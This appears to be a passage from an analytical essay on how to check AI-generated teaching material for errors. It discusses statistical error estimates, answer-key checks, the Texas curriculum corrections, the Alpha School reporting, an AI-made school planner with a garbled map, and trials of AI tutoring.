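An accuracy of 95% on 20 examples means that 19 passed and one failed. Let p be the share of accurate examples in the whole course. If the 20 are a random sample, the chance that at least 19 of them pass is

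20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰

If each example passes with probability p, the chance that at most one of 20 fails is 2.5% when p is about 75%, so seeing only one failure would be surprising if p were lower. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − p²⁰, which is 2.5% when p is about 99.9%. The 95% confidence interval for p is therefore 75% to 99.9%. At those rates, a course with 1,000 claims could contain from one to about 250 errors.

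Finding the same error rate in a larger sample would narrow the range.

| Errors found | Observed error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 0.1% to 25% |
| 5 in 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |

These intervals assume every verdict was right. Nguyen and colleagues adapted their checks from RAGAS, a method that usually has a model judge another AI system's answers. An answer can pass one of the RAGAS measures, faithfulness, even if the page behind it is wrong, and the "grounded" score for the university wiki has the same limit.

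The 268 references are links between chapters. Finding no invalid ones is useful, but it doesn't show that the linked chapters are correct. The checks also came before the team finished its 530 exam questions, so the published scores don't cover the finished answer keys.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that their mixed results are a good sign, because a check that some chapters fail must be measuring something. This is a fair point about the teaching standard, which half the chapters failed. It is less reassuring about accuracy, because the study lacked expert review, the step most likely to catch a plausible false claim.

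Nguyen and colleagues also report that three learners studied only the knowledge base and passed the NVIDIA exam, which an independent company marks. This is encouraging, but they don't claim a general pass rate. If only 37% of such learners could pass, a group of three would still all pass about one time in twenty. Candidates can also pass with some wrong beliefs, because they don't need full marks.

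NASBA, an association of American accountancy boards, approved professional education credits for a program built with the same method. Its review covers a program's design and delivery, which is different from checking each claim.

The remaining evidence is weaker. AI agents read the knowledge base chapter by chapter and listed 1,267 risks of multi-agent systems. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a test of whether the knowledge base is complete and well organised. But agents could produce an equally long list from pages that contain mistakes, and might repeat some of those mistakes in it.

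### What students' results can show about an answer key

Answer keys, unlike ordinary text, can be checked using students' answers. Nguyen and colleagues cite a field study of 91 classes in which AI-written questions performed about as well as questions experts had written for standardised exams. The comparison used item response theory, which relates a student's chance of getting a question right to their overall ability.

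A wrong answer key can make weaker students appear to do better than stronger ones on a question. Suppose 40 statistics students take a test on which the key gives n as the divisor for an unbiased estimate of variance, when the correct answer is n − 1. Of the 20 students with the best total scores, 15 answer n − 1 and 5 answer n, so only 25% are marked right. Of the other 20, 12 answer n, so 60% are marked right. A teacher who sees this pattern should check the key.

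This works only if some students know the correct answer when the key is wrong. If the whole class learned the divisor from the same faulty lesson, nearly everyone will answer n and the question will look easy. Many people use a coding assistant's tutorials alone, so they have no class to compare with.

### Errors in ordinary textbooks

An error rate for an AI-made course would be easier to interpret if compared with the rate for a similar human-written course. Published textbook reviews usually give the number of errors but not the number of statements checked, so a rate can't be calculated from them.

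In 2016 a member of the Texas State Board of Education asked seven professors and a high-school teacher to review a proposed textbook, *Mexican American Heritage*. According to Education Week's *Texas Commission Slams Mexican-American Text* (2016), they listed 141 errors. They considered many of these racially charged, so the list probably mixes factual mistakes with objections to how the book portrayed people.

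Texas later found far more to fix in Bluebonnet, a reading and mathematics curriculum the state developed itself. Pearson (2026), in *State Board of Education approves over 4,200 updates and fixes*, reported that the board approved the changes in February by nine votes to six. They included copyright updates and corrections to punctuation and factual errors, so the total doesn't show how many factual errors children read. One board member was concerned that the state had failed the students who had already used the lessons that year.

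These lessons had gone through an approval process. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in January that publishers in Texas sign affidavits indicating that the authors checked their materials for errors. An affidavit can make someone responsible, but it doesn't show how carefully anyone checked. In February, the Texas Tribune (2026) added that the board's rules include no accountability measures for errors in the state's own materials.

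Neither count is a good baseline. Both texts were politically controversial, which gave people a reason to look for faults, and a less controversial book might contain just as many that nobody has listed. It is also unclear whether AI was used to make Bluebonnet.

Error rates can be calculated for two of the results described earlier. The high-school statistics exam had two wrong keys among 25 multiple-choice questions, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 26%. The published proof of the classification of finite simple groups had 34 of the more serious errors in about 15,000 pages, or one every 440 pages. An exam key, a page of advanced mathematics and an example from a course on AI agents are very different things to check, so these rates don't show whether AI-made courses contain more or fewer errors than human-written ones.

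### Alpha School

Alpha School is a network of American private schools where pupils spend about two hours a day on academic work with software. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Alpha has no traditional teachers. The adults in the classroom, called guides, motivate the pupils but don't plan lessons or grade homework. At an ordinary school, a teacher preparing a lesson may notice that a question makes no sense. Without that check, Alpha has to find such faults before the lesson reaches a pupil.

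Citing former employees and leaked documents, 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* reported that Alpha's AI was generating faulty lesson plans, which the company's own documents said sometimes did "more harm than good". The reporter, Emanuel Maiberg, discussed poorly constructed lessons and illogical multiple-choice questions in WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026).

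Alpha told WBUR that it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology, privacy practices and AI tools. The published statement doesn't mention the internal documents or explain how the company checks a lesson. A spokesperson later said in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* that the school's learning scientists are constantly "poking holes in everything". This suggests that people examine the system, but the remark doesn't show how many lessons they read or what they find.

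Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a summary of the 404 Media investigation, lists also using AI to check the lessons among the accusations against Alpha. *Incept*, a marketing page from AE Studio, one of the school's contractors, describes using GPT-5 to make 595 language lessons for pupils in grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. The process had 14 stages and more than 60 automated checks, covering reading level, format, difficulty and factual accuracy.

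Ordinary software can't easily judge whether a new reading passage is factually accurate, so a model probably made some of those judgements. Alpha's staff could also preview the videos and request changes, and its academic team compared the articles with lessons from IXL, the commercial product the articles were meant to replace.

AI therefore probably helped to check at least some of Alpha's AI-made material. But AE Studio's page doesn't show that its lessons were the ones the leaked documents criticised. Alpha may also have used InceptBench, a tool that scores educational content with an LLM. The tool's name and its owner, Trilogy Education Services, suggest a possible link, but its public description doesn't say whether Alpha used it.

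AE Studio generated more than a million quiz questions and rejected 93.5% of them, leaving 66,413. The rejection rate doesn't measure how many of the remaining questions are wrong. Suppose 20% of the original questions had wrong answer keys. If the checks rejected questions mainly for their wording or difficulty, about 20% of the remaining questions, or more than 13,000, would still have wrong keys. If the checks were ten times less likely to accept a question with a wrong key than one with a right key, about 2.4% of the remaining questions, or 1,600, would have wrong keys. An expert could estimate the real number by working out the answers to a random sample, but AE Studio reports no such check.

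The company reports that Alpha's team rated 91.9% of the new articles better than the IXL versions. This is the customer's judgement of quality, and a well-written article can be better overall and still contain a false sentence.

AE Studio also reports a pilot with 21 students. Of the 19 who completed the lessons and whose results counted, 15 improved, one stayed level and three declined. Test scores rose by 17.8 percentage points. The pilot had no comparison group that studied something else, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the lessons rather than from practice with the test or other schoolwork.

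The schools' own results are mixed. Arshad, citing internal data obtained by *The New York Times*, writes that 42% of Alpha's students met its goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading. About half of the students in kindergarten to grade 8 missed the goal in mathematics, and about a fifth missed it in reading. The goal is demanding, so students who missed it might still have learned faster than students elsewhere. Alpha's students may also differ from other children in ways that affect their scores. The data can't show whether faulty lessons held anyone back.

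Alpha's software has also spread to public schools in Texas and South Carolina, where over 2,600 pupils use it, according to Arshad. Public schools cannot remove pupils who struggle, and they don't offer prizes as Alpha's private schools do. Any errors in the lessons will also reach many more children, although the company can correct a shared lesson everywhere at once.

Teachers can stay involved when an AI judge is used. In the Chartered College of Teaching's *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, the developers of Aila, a British lesson assistant, describe how teachers adapt each lesson plan step by step while the software draws on a large store of existing lessons. A model then helps evaluate the results. The developers compared its ratings with those of human evaluators and used the differences to improve it. This gives both the teacher and the model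 a chance to catch mistakes, though a teacher in a hurry may still miss them.

### A school planner and a map of "Venecky"

In August 2026, a boy at Farnsley Middle School in Louisville came home from his first day and asked, "Mom, did you know that we live in Venecky?" He had found a map in his new school planner that labeled Kentucky "Venecky", Louisiana "Lookoong" and Alabama "Alotome" (WDRB, 2026). His mother, Stacey Morris, also found a distorted periodic table and unreadable phases of the moon.

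Morris suspected that someone had used AI, but neither the school nor the district confirmed it. The local station reported in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* (Schanie) that the school had designed the planner itself. Only three schools in the district printed their own.

Nothing in the reports shows that anyone checked the pages against an atlas or a chemistry book before the school handed them out. Even a quick look would have revealed the map's errors. A script could also compare the map's labels with a list of the 50 states, although it would first have to read the labels from the picture.

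Morris emailed the principal on the first day and says she got no reply. After WDRB asked about the planner, administrators warned teachers of a "LOT of mistakes" on pages 19 to 36 and told them to have students tear out those pages. This was a sensible quick fix, and it meant that nobody had to work out which other facts on those pages were wrong.

Parents in Houston complained about similar faults a few weeks later. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) repeats another outlet's report of a map with misspelled or invented place names, a story whose characters changed names, and odd-looking animals. KTRH doesn't say which program made the material or whether a teacher reviewed it.

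The station interviewed Jean Burk, who wrote a guide for college applicants. Burk recommended giving the AI more precise instructions and then asking it to audit the result a second or third time. Burk also told teachers to treat AI output as a first draft and review it themselves, which is much better advice. An audit by the same model might reveal that a character's name has changed, since both names are in the story, but Song's experiment suggests that repeated passes in one session add little.

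Bluebonnet also drew attention in Colorado, where Laura DeWitt, the vice president of a local school board, looked through the materials on the first day of school, Chalkbeat reported. A story about a Japanese man who came to Houston in 1904 to plant rice had a map that showed the city next to Florida. DeWitt called such mistakes "robot errors", but that is a guess about their origin, since people can also misplace a city on a map.

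The district stopped using the reading lessons on the third day of school, amid objections mainly to their religious content and to how administrators had adopted them. By then, Texas was paying $8 million to correct known mistakes in the curriculum.

Most of the errors in these stories are easy to see. A child who lives in Kentucky can tell that "Venecky" is wrong without looking it up, and a reader can notice a changed name by looking back a page. The stories are much weaker evidence about plausible errors. If the planner had given a wrong but reasonable-looking melting point for iron, a pupil would probably have copied it down, and no reporter would have heard about it.

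Visible errors are more likely than plausible ones to become news, so we can't use news reports to judge which kind is more common. Image generators may stop misspelling the names of states. Readers would then lose one obvious sign that nobody had checked a page, but the remaining facts would be no more reliable.

### The learner as the last check

A learner can catch an error by already knowing the right answer, by noticing that two parts of the lesson conflict, or by trying something that doesn't work. The boy in Louisville caught the error because he already knew the name of his state. The student with the variance tutorial can't catch the error in any of these ways, because the formula is unfamiliar, the quiz matches the text, and the code runs.

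The planner also had many readers. Suppose each of 300 pupils has a 1% chance of noticing a particular error, independently of the others. The chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance is 1% for a tutorial that an assistant writes for one person. A widely used textbook can improve because a few readers out of thousands write to the publisher. A private lesson has no such readers. If the assistant writes a new version for each student, correcting one version also doesn't correct the others.

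The calculation is optimistic even for the school, because pupils in one class have mostly learned the same things. If none of them knows the melting point of iron, adding more pupils won't help. Even when a pupil notices an error, somebody has to report it and somebody else has to act on the report. Morris's email apparently led to nothing until a television station called. The thousands of faults in Bluebonnet likewise remained after children had begun using it, although children couldn't be expected to report some of them, such as missing copyright notices.

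These cases don't show how often learners miss plausible errors. Researchers can measure this by giving one group a lesson with planted errors and a similar group the same lesson without them. Both groups mark anything they think is wrong and later take a test whose answer key comes from an independent source. In an invented example, 10 of 100 students flag the false sentence about n, and 70 of the 100 give n as the divisor on the test. Of 100 students who read the correct sentence instead, 20 give n. The planted error would then account for the difference of 50 percentage points.

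The second group is necessary because some students will choose n whatever the lesson says. It also shows how often learners flag true sentences, which matters because a student who doubts everything will notice every planted error but won't learn much. Experimenters should also word the instructions carefully, since people told to look for mistakes will look harder than they would at home.

Interactive tutoring adds another difficulty because the tutor also assesses the learner's work. Nguyen and colleagues cite a test of LLMs across 223 subject areas, where the models were no better than chance at labelling learners' incorrect steps. Newer models may do much better, but a beginner would find it hard to dispute a wrong assessment.

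### Trials in which students learned more

AI tutoring can still work well. Scientific American describes a randomised experiment in an introductory physics course at Harvard in 2025. Some students used an AI tutor that the professors had trained, while others did active learning in class. The median learning gain was more than twice as high for the students who used the tutor.

The other students had active teaching, which makes the result more impressive than if they had only listened to a lecture. But the professors who prepared the tutor knew the physics and how students learn it, so the study did not test what happens when a beginner asks a general-purpose model for a lesson and no expert is involved.

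Greg Kestin, the study's lead author, warns that students who learn and take tests under similar conditions can develop "brittle knowledge", which they can't apply elsewhere. Kelly Miller, a co-author, uses AI and recorded lectures for basic material to leave class time for more complex work. Miller thinks Alpha's emphasis on active learning improves on most schools, but questions the point of teaching without a relationship between teacher and student.

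In other trials the AI helps a human tutor. Nguyen and colleagues cite a randomised trial of one such system, Tutor CoPilot, which raised the share of students who mastered a topic by 4 percentage points, and by 9 points among students whose tutors had lower ratings. Tutors can ignore a bad suggestion. The lower-rated tutors presumably had more to learn from the suggestions, but they may also have been less able to recognise a bad one.

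Other results suggest that some of the benefit comes from features that don't require AI. Scientific American cites a 2025 review of 28 studies with nearly 5,000 school pupils in total. AI-driven tutoring systems generally had positive effects, but they had a negligible advantage over simpler systems that also made pupils work actively. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT or Google did better on simple tasks straight away, but later remembered about as much as people who had used an electronic textbook.

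A successful trial doesn't show that every statement in the material was right. Suppose students using an AI lesson average 17 out of 20 on a test, and those using a textbook average 15. The AI lesson is better overall, even if everyone who used it gets the variance question wrong. If the same assistant also wrote the test, its answer key might wrongly list n as the correct answer, and the trial would count the students' mistake as learning.
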